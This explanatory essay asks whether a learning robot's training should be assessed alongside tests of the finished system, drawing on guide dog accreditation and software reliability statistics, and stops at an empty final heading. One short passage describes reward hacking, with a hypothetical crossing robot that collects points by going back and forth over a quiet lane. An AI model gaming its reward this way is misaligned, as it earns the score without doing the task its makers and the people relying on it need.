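# Should a learning system's training be assessed as part of its safety evaluation?

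## The question and the terms it needs

A learning system is a machine whose behaviour comes from data or experience instead of rules written by a programmer. Training adjusts the machine's internal settings until it performs as its makers want. Some learning systems do work in which a mistake can injure someone, so an assessor must judge whether they are safe enough to use. The familiar method is to test the finished machine. Researchers and engineers disagree about whether that is enough for a learning system or whether the assessor must also examine its training.

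One example of a learning system is a four-legged robot that guides blind pedestrians across streets. The user holds a handle on its back, and the robot decides when to leave the kerb. It learned to make that decision through reinforcement learning, rather than following a rule written by a programmer. Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error in which a score, called the reward, makes the behaviour that earned it more likely.

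This robot guide is invented, but existing systems can do parts of its job. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reports that users in the Chinese city of Suzhou can book one of several dozen four-legged guide robots, called Xiaosu, through an app, and that China has only about 400 guide dogs for some 17.3 million visually impaired people. A start-up in Chengdu is testing another robot on the street with blind volunteers, and Science and Technology Daily's *“赛博导盲犬”上岗，视障人士出行更顺畅* (2026) reports that it recognises traffic lights and crosses junctions. In *Why did the Robot Cross the Road?*, Radwan, Winterhalter and colleagues (2017) trained a program to predict from laser and radar data when a road without pedestrian lights is safe to cross. The robot trained most like the robot guide is Milo, which Golemo, Moniz and colleagues (2026) built from a commercial robot dog for about 2,000 dollars and describe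 in *Milo, a Fully Autonomous Indoor/Outdoor Robotic Guide Dog*. Unlike the robot guide, Milo cannot cross streets and keeps to pavements and indoor floors.

### What training changes

Milo's sensors feed an overhead map that marks the walkable ground, walls, obstacles, pedestrians, the robot and its user. Four times a second, a neural network takes in the latest map and the two before it and puts out three commands: how fast to go forward, how fast to go sideways and how fast to turn. Engineers call such a network a policy. It is in effect a long formula full of numbers that training adjusts.

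Golemo and colleagues trained the policy in a simulator that draws random paths and places walls, obstacles and pedestrians along them. The simulator scores the robot's movements with a reward of 14 terms. Eight are penalties, one for each way the robot or its user can hit a wall, an obstacle or a pedestrian or leave the path. The other six favour a steady forward speed and keeping two zones around the robot and the user clear, and discourage sideways drift, turning and jerky motion. An algorithm then shifts the policy's settings a little so that actions that led to more reward become more likely, and the cycle repeats. Training searches for the settings, θ, that make the average of R, the total reward over one simulated walk, as high as possible. For Milo, the search took about ten minutes, and the team then put the policy on the real robot without further training.

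The designers write the reward, the simulator and the algorithm, and training produces the behaviour, such as how to walk round a rubbish bin. *Auditing Robot Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* (2021) describes this as both the method's attraction, because the designer need not specify the behaviour exactly, and its weakness, because the trained model comes with very weak guarantees, or none, about its behaviour in use. In a mild example, Milo's policy may steer the robot close to an obstacle to leave the user more room. This is one reason the team added a separate filter, with fixed rules, that slows or blocks movements towards nearby objects.

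Reward hacking is earning the training reward in a way the designers did not intend. It can happen when the reward does not match what they wanted. For example, a street-crossing robot that earned a point for every completed crossing might learn to go back and forth over the same quiet lane.

### Finished, frozen and still learning

The finished system is the system as it stands when training ends and the maker offers it for use. A finished system may keep learning in use. If the maker switches learning off, its settings no longer change and it is a frozen system. A frozen robot guide still responds to a street it has never seen, but with the settings it had at release, however many crossings it has made since. Milo's policy is frozen because all its learning took place in the simulator.

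The alternative is continual learning, in which the system keeps learning while it is in use. A robot guide of this kind might adjust itself after every crossing, according to how hard its user pulled back on the handle. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing working robots, points out that such a robot may differ substantially on day 90 from the one assessed on day 0. *ARC* also describes an intermediate arrangement with "gated" updates, in which the robot's behaviour changes only when the maker releases a new version. Each version must first pass regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check that nothing has broken.

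### Product evidence, process evidence and the safety case

Product evidence is evidence from testing or inspecting the finished system. Golemo and colleagues gathered some by comparing the learned policy with a conventional route planner on an S-shaped wooden bridge, with three runs each. The planner, which ignores the user's position, led the user into the edge of the course every time. The policy never did, although at higher speeds the robot itself collided twice and the team had to step in. On a tight course around a bin and a planter, the policy again protected the user, but the robot touched the planter in two of three runs. Results from a planned trial with oncoming pedestrians were so unrepeatable that the team reported only general impressions. The twelve measured runs, six with each controller, can show that one controller protects the user better than the other, but they are far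 too few to show how often either would fail in a year of daily walks.

Process evidence concerns how a system was made, including its data, training method, staff and their records. The most important part is the training record, which is whatever the makers keep from training, such as data, reward rules, logs, notes on changes, and saved versions of the system. A version saved partway through training is called a checkpoint. Milo's published description contains useful process evidence. The simulator had paths, intersections, walls, obstacles and pedestrians but no vehicles, so an assessor could tell from the description alone that the policy had no practice with traffic. The record also has an important gap, because Milo finds the walkable path and detects pedestrians with ready-made networks that other developers trained.

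Assessors need a way to bring such material together, and in several industries they use a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system or activity is safe enough in a stated setting. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, drew up templates for such arguments about machines with learned components. For the robot guide, one claim might be that at signalled crossings in one city, in daylight, the robot will not lead its user into the road while traffic is moving. The argument would break that claim into smaller ones (the robot recognises the signal, it detects a car that runs the light, it stops when the user pulls back), and each would need evidence. According to the slide set *The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, that evidence should relate to the product or derive from it. A safety case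 can also include evidence about training, however, and the dispute is over whether the smaller claims need it.

*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems?* (2021) uses a definition of certification under which a third party gives written assurance that a "product, process, or service" meets specified requirements. Under that definition, an outside body could certify the robot guide, the way its maker trained it, or both, so this term also leaves open whether training should be assessed.

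### Where the question comes from

In *Towards the Safety of Human-in-the-Loop Robotics*, Eder, Harper and Leonards (2014) considered factory robots that work beside people and learn new tasks by watching a worker perform them. They noted that traditional assurance assumes that the system is in its final form before use and that assessors can foresee every condition it will meet. A technical specification for such robots, then in preparation, rested on the same assumptions because it required the hardware, software, workplace and task to be complete before the hazard analysis. A robot that learns new tasks on the factory floor has no final form at the time of that analysis. Eder and colleagues concluded that each newly learnt task, "and also the learning process itself", needs safety assurance.

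Three years later Winfield, a professor of robotics at UWE Bristol, put the problem more bluntly in a blog post that Robohub republished as *The infrastructure of life part 1* (2017). He wrote that certification assumes a system will never change, but a system that learns changes by definition, so its certificate lapses as soon as it learns. He gave this as the reason aircraft autopilots do not learn.

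A reader objected underneath the post that a machine need not learn in the field. The maker can train it, freeze it for release and test the frozen version, then use data from the field to train and test the next release. Winfield granted that training offline "solves the learning problem", but answered that it leaves what he called the black box problem, that engineers cannot look inside a trained neural network and find out why it made a particular decision. He thought this impossible in principle for such networks. That is a strong claim, and designers can at least make part of the decision easier to check. Milo's policy works from a map that a person can read, so an engineer can check what information the policy had when the robot turned left, if not why it turned. The exchange still separates two problems that Winfield's post had nearly merged. Freezing the system gives the tester a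 fixed object to test, but it doesn't explain the object's behaviour, and so gives no assurance that the behaviour will carry over to a crossing outside the test.

Developers also have to freeze a system's learning before its final validation. Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2019) warn in *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics* that a modification just before deployment can void all earlier validation. Suppose the robot guide passes its street tests but hesitates too long at the kerb, and a developer trains it for one more night to correct this. Users then receive a version that nobody has tested, even though its learning is off and its test report is genuine. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues do not conclude that makers should confine all learning to the laboratory, because that would rule out many applications whose purpose is to adapt to the user.

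Some of the literature on certification leaves out systems that change in operation. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (2023) covers only systems whose behaviour stays the same in operation. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021), from a working group with members in the aircraft, railway and car industries, covers only supervised learning, in which the training examples come with the right answers, and only if the learning ends before the system enters service. The group called the restriction reasonable and pragmatic. It would exclude even a robot guide that no longer learns, because the robot learned from rewards and not from labelled examples.

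### Reasons for assessing training, and positions on it

People want training assessed for different reasons. One is that the training record may reveal something about the finished robot that tests would miss or take years to find, such as that no simulated crossing took place in rain. *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* gives a more formal version of this reason. In conventional safety-critical software, an assessor can trace a piece of code back to the written requirement it serves. A number inside a neural network came from example data, so an assessor can trace it to a requirement only by mapping the data to the requirements too.

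Another reason to assess training is that people can get hurt during it. Eder and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning raises this worry in particular because the learner has to perform undesirable actions as well as desirable ones, and learns from penalties to avoid the undesirable ones. A step in front of a lorry harms no one in a simulator, but it could kill a volunteer holding the robot's handle. That risk exists even if the finished robot is faultless or never goes on sale.

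The remaining reason is continued learning. If the robot guide keeps adjusting itself with its user, training is part of the product's operation, and an assessor who ignores it misses part of that operation. In *We know how to build smarter robots*, Kolhar (2026), a test engineer at the robot maker Figure AI writing in a personal capacity, argues that once a robot continuously rewrites its own policy, testing has to cover the safety of the learning as well as current performance. He considers conventional methods reasonable for robots that only imitate recorded demonstrations, provided that testers deliberately probe situations beyond the training data.

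Positions differ in how much weight they give these reasons. At one end is the view that assessors should test the finished system and leave its development to the maker. Wassyng, Maibaum and Lawford (2010) defended this view for ordinary software in *On Software Certification*, using the example of a baby walker. Regulators are unlikely to evaluate the manufacturer's development process. Instead, they measure the force needed to tip the walker when it runs into an obstruction, and how well it resists tipping when a child leans over the side. Wassyng and colleagues found it strange that pacemakers, by contrast, faced generic standards for how their software was developed. They admitted that product testing does not catch every hazard. The stability tests would not have shown whether a baby in the walker would fall down unprotected stairs, and Canada eventually banned walkers. *Auditing Robot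 Learning for Safety and Compliance during Deployment* also focuses on the finished product, though for machines that learn, and calls for a systematic audit of trained models before they go into use.

A middle position bases the safety case on tests of the finished robot and uses the training record as supporting evidence, to help the assessor choose the tests and interpret the results. Kolhar's advice to probe beyond the training data requires at least this, since the tester has to know what the data contained. The most demanding position requires assessing both, so that good test results do not make up for unexamined training. Eder and colleagues take this position for robots that learn beside a worker, where there is both a hazard and continued learning. It is less clear how far their argument applies to a robot that learned in a simulator and then stopped learning, and they suggest virtual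 environments as a way to protect people during learning.

The robot guide helps show that these commitments can be held separately. If the robot learns entirely in a simulator and is then frozen, its training endangers nobody, because nobody is near it while it learns. An assessor in the tradition of the baby walker can also decline to read the training record, on the ground that enough test crossings will reveal whatever matters. A colleague might agree that the training was safe but find a great deal of information in its logs. If the last week of training instead takes place on a real street with blind volunteers, the first assessor can insist on examining that week in advance, including the robot's top speed and who holds the stop button, and still refuse to count its records for or against the finished robot.

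Learning that continues after the sale is harder for the first assessor to accommodate, because a robot that passed its tests in March may behave differently by June. The assessor can either require new tests before any change takes effect, which amounts to the frozen releases that Winfield's reader proposed, or start assessing the process that produces the changes.

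## How guide dogs are assessed, from puppy to working team

Guide dogs learn their job, and their mistakes can injure people, so guide dog schools have long faced a similar question. They assess both the dog and its upbringing. The International Guide Dog Federation, which accredits schools, publishes the main international rules in *IGDF Standards 2026* (2025). It requires schools to test every fully trained dog and to keep records of how they bred, raised and trained it. In the terms used for machines, the test results are product evidence and the records are process evidence.

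### From the litter to formal training

Assessment starts with the parents. Before breeding from a dog, a school must check its hips, elbows, eyes and heart, run DNA tests and assess its behaviour. The school must also hold the dog's pedigree for at least three generations. The federation recommends that breeding records include how well each puppy and litter turned out, so breeders can see which pairings produced working guides.

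The British charity Guide Dogs has more than 350 breeding dogs and breeds up to 1,400 puppies a year, according to its *Guiding principles*. Staff use DNA tests, their own judgement and estimated breeding values to choose breeding pairs. An estimated breeding value is a statistical estimate of how strongly a dog will pass on a trait, such as nervousness, based on records of the dog and its relatives.

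Europe has been preparing a series of standards for assistance dogs, EN 17984. The June 2024 draft of part 3, which appears on iTeh Standards' *Assistance dogs* page, covers the skills that staff need. A breeding specialist follows each puppy from birth to eight weeks, records its growth and behaviour, and uses a consistent measuring tool to assess whether it suits the work. A puppy selector runs further tests and has to justify the choice of household to raise the puppy. According to the draft, Europe had no agreed competencies for these jobs, which created a high risk of users receiving poorly trained dogs.

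Puppies move to a volunteer's home after the age of seven weeks. There they get used to people, household noise and traffic. The school must keep a history of each puppy's progress, with reports on its behaviour and on supervisors' visits.

Formal training can begin once the dog is at least twelve months old and staff have judged it fit for guide work. The federation requires, among other things, confidence around unfamiliar sights and sounds, concentration despite distractions, little urge to chase and no aggression. At the Canadian charity CNIB, each instructor trains about four dogs at a time. According to CNIB's *Inside Scoop*, instructors spend the first two weeks bonding with the dog and checking and strengthening its obedience and impulse control. Full training takes three months to a year, depending on the school. Throughout, the school must record what training the dog received,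 how long it lasted and how the dog performed.

Not every guide dog has a complete history, because schools may also buy dogs or accept them as donations, including adults. They must assess such a dog's health and behaviour before accepting it, but checking its parents' health results is only recommended. A record of the dog's early life is therefore useful but not required for entry. Every dog must have a record of its formal training.

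### The blindfold test and the match with a handler

Before a school gives a dog to a client, a guide dog mobility instructor must assess the dog's work, wearing a blindfold for part of the assessment. These instructors are qualified both to train dogs and to teach their future handlers. Without the blindfold, the instructor might see a kerb coming and slow down before the dog does, which would help the dog.

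The dog has to steer round obstacles with enough room for the person beside it, stop at kerbs and steps, and cross roads in a straight line. The handler decides when to start crossing, but the dog must refuse to move if a vehicle would hit them, even when the handler tells it to go on. This skill, described in Faunalytics' *Let Me Lead*, is usually called "intelligent disobedience". A robot guide that decides for itself when to leave the kerb would be making a judgement that the dog's test does not cover, because schools leave that judgement to the human.

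Some assessors go further than the federation requires. *Balancing Objectivity and Welfare* describes an independent certification protocol with two 45-minute walks. On the first, the dog guides its blindfolded trainer along a set route from the school's campus into city streets. On the second, after a break of at least half an hour, it guides a blind tester it has only just met. The second walk helps show whether the dog's skill depends on working with its trainer.

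Even so, a ninety-minute test is a small sample of a dog's work. *See Spot Guide* (Hata, Trikasemsak and colleagues, 2024), a study of a robot as a navigation assistant, puts a guide dog's working life at about six years. A dog that guides for one hour a day over that time works about 2,200 hours, and the test lasts less than a thousandth as long. A dog that makes a serious mistake once a month could easily pass. The months of training the instructor has already seen are a much larger sample, although they come from a dog that was still learning.

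A good dog can still be wrong for a particular person. The instructor matching them considers walking speed, size, temperament, home life and the routes the client uses. Lloyd (2019) studied 118 partnerships between 50 handlers and their dogs, all from federation schools, to find out what made matches succeed or fail. She describes matching as "an art as much as a science", which suggests that schools can reduce little of it to a score.

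Client and dog then train together for at least ten days. At the end, one or more experts must evaluate the client, the dog and how they work as a team. The federation recommends, but does not require, that the people who delivered this training not be the only ones to certify the team. The European draft lists separate assessors for the applicant, the dog in training and the team, but it allows one person to hold several roles if they have the competencies for each.

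The school must offer support for as long as the team works. If the team's safety is in doubt, the school should make every effort to send a qualified staff member. Dogs see a vet at least once a year, but the federation sets no fixed interval for re-testing how they guide. Follow-up happens when the client asks for it or the school judges it necessary.

### Checks on the school

The federation does not test each dog itself. It inspects the schools, and the International Guide Dog Federation's *IGDF Standards Overview* gives the interval between full re-assessments as five years. Each dog has to meet its own school's training requirements, which, according to the International Guide Dog Federation's *Our Mission* page, the federation regularly reviews and verifies. The two kinds of check run side by side at every stage:

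| Stage | Check on the dog or team | Check on the school |
|---|---|---|
| Breeding | Parents' health, DNA and behaviour | Breeding records and staff expertise |
| Puppy raising | Reports on each puppy's progress | Supervision and support of volunteers |
| Formal training | Suitability at entry, then skills | Training records, methods and staff qualifications |
| Final test of the dog | Guiding, partly under blindfold | Use of a qualified instructor |
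| Matching and team training | Client and dog, separately and together | Training plan and arrangements for certification |
| Working life | Yearly health check, follow-up when needed | Lifetime support for teams, re-assessment every five years |

Staff qualifications are part of the evidence about the training process. To qualify, a guide dog trainer must have trained at least six dogs, two of them without supervision. An instructor must also have taken at least six teams from matching to qualification. An outsider who trusts a school's signature on a dog's certificate relies partly on these rules.

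Many of the rules for schools also serve to protect the dogs, because training can hurt them. The federation bans shock collars and prong collars, limits the number of litters a female may have and regulates the kennels. Guide Dogs has committed to avoiding physical punishment, such as a jerk on the lead. The risk of harm is a good reason to supervise training, but these rules don't show that a dog's history helps predict how well it will guide. They therefore shouldn't count as a precedent for examining the training of machines.

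United States law requires much less. Under the Americans with Disabilities Act, a service animal is a dog individually trained to do work or perform tasks for a person with a disability. The owner may train the dog without professional help, and a shop or restaurant may not demand a certificate. Staff may ask whether the person needs the dog because of a disability and what work or task it can perform. They may turn the dog away if it is not housebroken, or if it is out of control and the handler does nothing about it.

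This rule governs who may bring a dog into a building, and even a dog that leads its owner off kerbs could satisfy it. So the Act is weak evidence that guide dogs are safe without assessment, and American schools can still seek the federation's accreditation. The Act does show that when the law requires no records, staff at the door have only the owner's word and what they can see for themselves.

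### Whether early records predict success

Schools have a strong financial reason to spot unsuitable dogs early, because a guide dog in the United States costs 40,000 to 60,000 dollars, including support for the handler, according to Hata and colleagues. Faunalytics reports that most puppies bred by guide dog schools do not become guide dogs and go into other service work or become pets. Bray, Sammel and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of maternal investment, temperament, and cognition on guide dog success*, put the success rate at about 70 per cent. Their rate is higher because it covers only dogs that enter formal training, after schools have already dropped some of the puppies.

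Bray and colleagues followed 98 puppies from birth to adulthood. Puppies whose mothers gave them more attention were more likely to fail, while those whose mothers nursed in positions that made them work harder for milk were more likely to succeed. As young adults, the dogs that failed also tended to be slower at a multistep puzzle and to persist with moves that did not work. The sample is small, and it includes even fewer mothers because littermates share one.

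*An evidence-based decision assistance model for predicting training outcome in juvenile guide dogs* (Harvey, Craigon and colleagues, 2017) reports a larger study, of 1,401 dogs. Training supervisors answered 39 questions about dogs aged five, eight and twelve months. The answers produced seven scales, including distractibility, trainability and general anxiety. For each scale, scores from at least one of the three ages were associated with the later outcome of training.

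An association found across 1,401 dogs is not enough to predict reliably whether one dog will qualify. If about 70 per cent of the dogs in training qualify, someone who predicts success for every dog will be right about 70 per cent of the time. Predictions from puppy records need to be more accurate than that before a school should use them to drop a dog.

These studies have a more basic limit as evidence about safety, because they measure whether the school qualifies a dog and don't count accidents afterwards. Suppose two dogs pass the blindfold test equally well, but one was an anxious puppy. The studies support watching the anxious puppy more closely during training, but they cannot show whether it is the more dangerous guide once both dogs have passed. That comparison is the important one for the dispute about learning systems, because the maker also releases only a system that has passed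 its tests.

### A robot on the guide dog course

In *GuideNav*, Hwang, Giudice and colleagues (2025) tested a robot on a standard evaluation course for guide dogs. They fitted a commercial four-legged robot with a single camera and a rigid harness handle. A researcher first drove it along the route by remote control while the camera recorded pictures. When the robot later walked the route by itself, one neural network matched the current camera view to the stored pictures and chose the next one to head for. Another network estimated the distance and direction to where that picture was taken, and a controller turned the estimate into speed and turning commands.

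Teaching the robot a route in this way adds pictures to a memory but does not change the networks' settings, so it is not training in the sense used for learning systems. The settings came from earlier training, partly on very large collections of images from the internet.

One professional guide dog trainer wore a blindfold and held the robot's handle while a second trainer assessed the walk. On the 730-metre loop, the robot made all 11 turns correctly but had one collision and needed human help once, with an unexpected obstacle. The second trainer still judged it "very safe in its movements". The blindfolded trainer gave it 52.5 out of 100 for usability, against 80 for a guide dog, and missed feeling a dog's movements through the harness, such as slowing before a curve.

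The robot took almost 19 minutes, averaging about 0.64 metres per second, less than half the 1.4 metres per second that Hwang and colleagues themselves say a guide robot should manage. It did well on the daily routes of three experienced guide dog handlers, who all reached their destinations, one on a round trip of just over two kilometres. The researchers had to step in six times over the 4.9 kilometres the robot covered with users, which included the evaluation loop.

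The course was a much easier test for the robot than it is for a dog. The researchers had taught the robot the exact loop, so the walk tested its memory for a route, and the trainers learned little about how it would guide elsewhere. After a single starting command it followed the stored path, whereas a dog must respond to its handler's directions along the way. By design, the robot had no component for planning a way around something new. Nor would anything in the system make it stop for a car and refuse to go on, as a guide dog can. Trainers also have a year or more of reports on a dog by the time it takes the test. For the robot they had only one walk, on which they could see that it turned correctly but not which streets or weather its networks had learned from.

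Hwang and colleagues present their robot as a system that follows familiar routes, and they say that developers could add a component for avoiding obstacles. Their trial supports that modest claim. It does not show that a robot has passed the guide dog test, because the course did not test most of what the federation assesses.

### How far the comparison holds for machines

Other writers have compared learning machines with working animals. *Communicative Capital for Prosthetic Agents* (Pilarski, Sutton and colleagues, 2017) discusses artificial arms that adapt to their users, and treats guide dogs as a biological example of the same kind of assistance. Scientific American likens reinforcement learning to teaching a dog to sit. These comparisons are about training and cooperation. Whether assessors should also judge a dog and a model alike depends on how they differ.

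The greatest difference between a dog and a model is that engineers can copy the model. They can send a thousand copies across the same simulated street, then repeat the crossing with only the weather changed. A dog gets tired and remembers the street, so its second crossing is never quite a repeat of the first. Schools rely on months of notes partly because they cannot run tests on that scale. Engineers can run such tests on a frozen model, which weakens the case for assessing its training.

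Copying a robot's model also copies its faults, so a missed fault affects every robot that uses the model, whereas an instructor who misjudges a dog affects one handler. Missing a fault is therefore more serious in a robot's model, but that doesn't settle whether to look for faults in tests or in the training record.

Engineers can also record a model's training far more completely than any school can record a puppy's life, keeping every example, every reward and a series of checkpoints. On this point, the case for assessing training is stronger for machines than for dogs because the evidence can be much better. *Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, 2023) proposes a scheme that would use this evidence, with the certifier verifying the training data, the training process and the model together. Guide dog schools do something similar with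 their breeding records, training records and blindfold test.

A complete training record can still be hard to understand. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a milder version of Winfield's black box problem, in which people can in principle reproduce every numerical operation in a finished model and still not follow the decision as a whole. Training logs are similarly hard to follow because of their scale. A supervisor's note that a puppy is nervous near lorries leaves out almost everything that happened to the puppy, but the instructor knows from it exactly what to test. A machine's logs are not as useful until someone extracts a similar observation from them.

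Dogs also keep learning after they qualify, whether or not the school wants them to, which is part of the reason schools provide lifetime support. That reason applies to a machine that learns in use, but not to a frozen model.

Finally, people have long experience with dogs, whose use as guides Pilarski and colleagues trace back to the 13th century. An instructor who watches a dog stay calm beside one bus can draw on experience with many other dogs to predict that it will stay calm beside the next. The federation's list of distractions, which includes food, other animals and people, comes from the same experience. Hata and colleagues point out that a stray ball or a friendly stranger is no problem for a robot. But the robot in *GuideNav* depends on recognising places, and Hwang and colleagues warn that changes in lighting or moved objects can make such systems lose their way, so they chose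 networks that cope better with these changes. A test designed around the weaknesses of dogs would focus on distractions such as food and animals instead. To design a test for a machine, the assessor needs to know what is likely to mislead that machine, which depends largely on what it encountered in training.

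## How robots that do not learn are assessed, and why tests alone are not enough

Assessors of a robot that follows written rules test the finished product and also examine how its maker wrote and checked the software. Guide dog schools keep records of a dog's upbringing partly because nobody can look inside a dog and read why it stops at a kerb. Engineers can read this robot's rules, so assessors have other reasons for examining its development. One is statistical and applies equally to robots that learn.

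### Hazards and protective functions

A conventional version of the robot guide would follow a programmer's rule for leaving the kerb. It could go only if the signal was green and its radar found no vehicle that could reach the crossing within ten seconds. Two standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) show how engineers assess such machines. ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots. ISO 13482, first published in 2014, covers personal care robots and is the closer fit for a robot that leads a person. Under both, the maker identifies the hazards and estimates the risk from each. It then designs out the hazards it can, adds protective functions against the others, and tells users about any remaining risk.

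Engineers often use a method called HAZOP to find hazards. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe it in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*. Analysts ask what might happen if an output of the system were late, wrong or absent. A late radar reading could send the robot and its user in front of a car, so the maker might add a second radar and an automatic stop. The automatic stop creates a new hazard, because the robot could stop by mistake halfway across the road and leave its user standing there. The analysts then have to repeat the analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby add that hazard analysis is not an exact science, and that makers of new kinds of machines have little experience to guide them and often turn to prototypes and simulation.

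Each protective function needs a reliability target. The general standard for safety functions that depend on electronics and software is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission. It has four safety integrity levels, which *Software safety* (Habli, Hawkins and Kelly, 2010) lists in a table. For a function that works continuously, level 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 allows at most one in 100 million hours.

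Validation tests come last. For the conventional robot guide, testers might measure how far it travels after an emergency stop, cover the radar to see whether the robot stays at the kerb, and push it sideways to see whether it falls on its user. These are tests of a finished product, much like those for the baby walker. But ISO 13482 also includes examining the software among its methods, because the tests cannot cover every situation the software has to handle.

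### Random and systematic faults

Hardware mostly fails at random, as when a brake pad wears down or a connector corrodes. Nobody can predict which brake will fail next, but engineers can use industry databases and tests on many brakes to estimate how many will fail in a year. They can also fit a second brake in case the first one fails.

Software does not wear out. Its faults are present from the beginning and remain throughout the system's life (Butler and Finelli, 1993, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*). Engineers call these systematic faults, because they come from a mistake in the specification or design and every copy has them. If the programmer of the robot guide forgot that trams can run against the direction of the other traffic, the robot will make the same mistake whenever a tram approaches from that direction, and so will a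 second computer running the same program.

Software can still have a failure rate, because a robot on the street receives its inputs in an unpredictable order. Butler and Finelli model this with a fixed probability that any given input leads to a failure. The rate therefore depends on where people use the robot as well as on the program. The tram fault, for example, would often cause failures in Zurich but never in a city without trams.

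The faults of a frozen learned policy are also systematic, because every copy shares them and the same sensor readings normally produce the same movement. In this respect, the learned robot guide is more like conventional software than like a brake or a dog.

### How assessors judge the software

Standards bodies cannot measure very low software failure rates directly, so they set requirements for how the software is developed. Under IEC 61508, a maker must develop software more rigorously to reach a higher integrity level. Similarly, in DO-178C, the guidance for aircraft software, and its predecessor DO-178B, the software level determines how many objectives the developer must meet and how many of those must be checked independently. Habli and colleagues point out that DO-178B explicitly does not assign a failure rate to software developed to a given level. An aircraft maker can therefore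 show that it followed the process for the most critical software, but it cannot conclude from this that the software fails less than once in a billion hours.

The central check in DO-178C is tracing. According to *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*, the developer must link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of that code and the test results. In the conventional robot guide, the ten-second requirement would be linked to a few lines of code that compare a vehicle's distance with its speed, and to tests with vehicles nine and eleven seconds away. A line of code that isn't linked to any requirement is a warning sign, because it may do something nobody asked for.

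Some of the evidence used to assess a robot that does not learn is product evidence, which an assessor can get by inspecting the finished system, for example by reading its code, without considering how the developer worked. Other evidence is process evidence, such as records of who reviewed the code, how they tested it and whether the testers were independent. Weaver, McDermid and Kelly observe in *Software Safety Arguments* that developers show software is fit for use mainly by appealing to process standards, with testing and similar evidence as support. The way these robots are assessed is therefore not a precedent for testing a finished learning system and ignoring its development.

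### How many clean crossings an assessor needs

If the robot guide fails on a fraction p of its crossings, and one crossing does not affect the next, its chance of completing n crossings without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below p, an assessor needs to see enough crossings without a failure that a robot with failure rate p would have at most a 5 per cent chance of completing them all. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives n of about 3/p. To show with the same confidence that it fails on fewer than one crossing in 100,000, the robot must complete about 300,000 crossings without a failure.

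One robot making 20 crossings a day would take 41 years to make that many crossings, but a fleet of 50 could finish in 300 days. However, one failure in 100,000 may be too many. If 1,000 people each crossed 20 roads a day with such a robot, they would make 7.3 million crossings a year, and at that rate about 73 would go wrong. A limit of one failure in ten million requires 30 million crossings without a failure, which would take the same fleet 82 years.

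If the robot fails once during the test, the assessor needs about 4.7/p crossings in total instead of 3/p, or 474,000 for the easier limit. If the maker then corrects the fault, the count strictly speaking begins again, because the corrected robot is a different one.

The same rule shows how far testing could go towards confirming the integrity levels of IEC 61508:

| Safety integrity level | Most dangerous failures allowed | Failure-free hours for 95% confidence | Time for one robot running without a break |
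|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 2 | 1 in 1 million hours | 3 million | 340 years |
| 3 | 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 4 | 1 in 100 million hours | 300 million | 34,000 years |

Engineers have known for decades that tests alone are not enough to assess safety. Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system at that limit fails on average once in about ten billion hours, so testers with a single copy would wait an average of 1,141,550 years to see one failure. The wait would be 114,155 years with ten copies and 114 years with 10,000. They thought such systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

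Kalra and Paddock (2016) reached a similar result in *Driving to Safety*. They thought self-driving cars would need to drive millions and perhaps billions of miles to demonstrate their reliability. According to *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, they calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The 3/p rule gives the same distance. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover it.

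The task looks especially hard when assessors count deaths, because deaths are rare. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to the study on an engineers' mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes instead. By his reading of one of the study's graphs, about a million miles would be enough to show that driverless cars crash no more often than cars with drivers, and 100 cars could cover that in a year. He argued that seat belts and air bags will continue to prevent most crashes from becoming fatal. An assessor of the robot guide could likewise count how often the robot steps off the kerb with a car too close, whether or not anyone gets hurt. This gives results sooner, but it assumes that near misses and injuries have the same causes, and pedestrians have no protection like air bags to keep the ratio of injuries to near misses steady.

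Developers can also test and repair a program repeatedly, then project the improvement forward, but reaching very high reliability this way can take impractically long. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from an earlier experiment. One program failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after one bug was removed, and on fewer than one in a thousand after six were removed. Extending the trend, they estimated that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the reliability of the flight system. Waiting for the last of these bugs to cause a failure would take about 340,000 years.

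Faster testing is more promising for a robot guide than for an aircraft. Butler and Finelli found that if a system receives only one input a day and testers can try an input in a tenth of a second, the million-year test shrinks to 1.3 years. They set this case aside because flight controls receive ten or more inputs a second. But a robot guide crosses roads only occasionally, and a simulator can repeat crossings at will. If a simulated crossing takes 20 seconds of computing, 1,000 copies of the policy could complete 30 million crossings in about a week.

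The result would depend on how accurately the simulator represented real use. Bloomfield and Rushby list the requirements for a valid statistical test, including that testers draw the cases at random from the conditions of real use, in the right proportions, and judge each result correctly. In a simulator without trams, the robot with the tram fault would get a perfect score over any number of crossings. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for validating functions at level 4, while another part describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate this way.

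### What process evidence is worth

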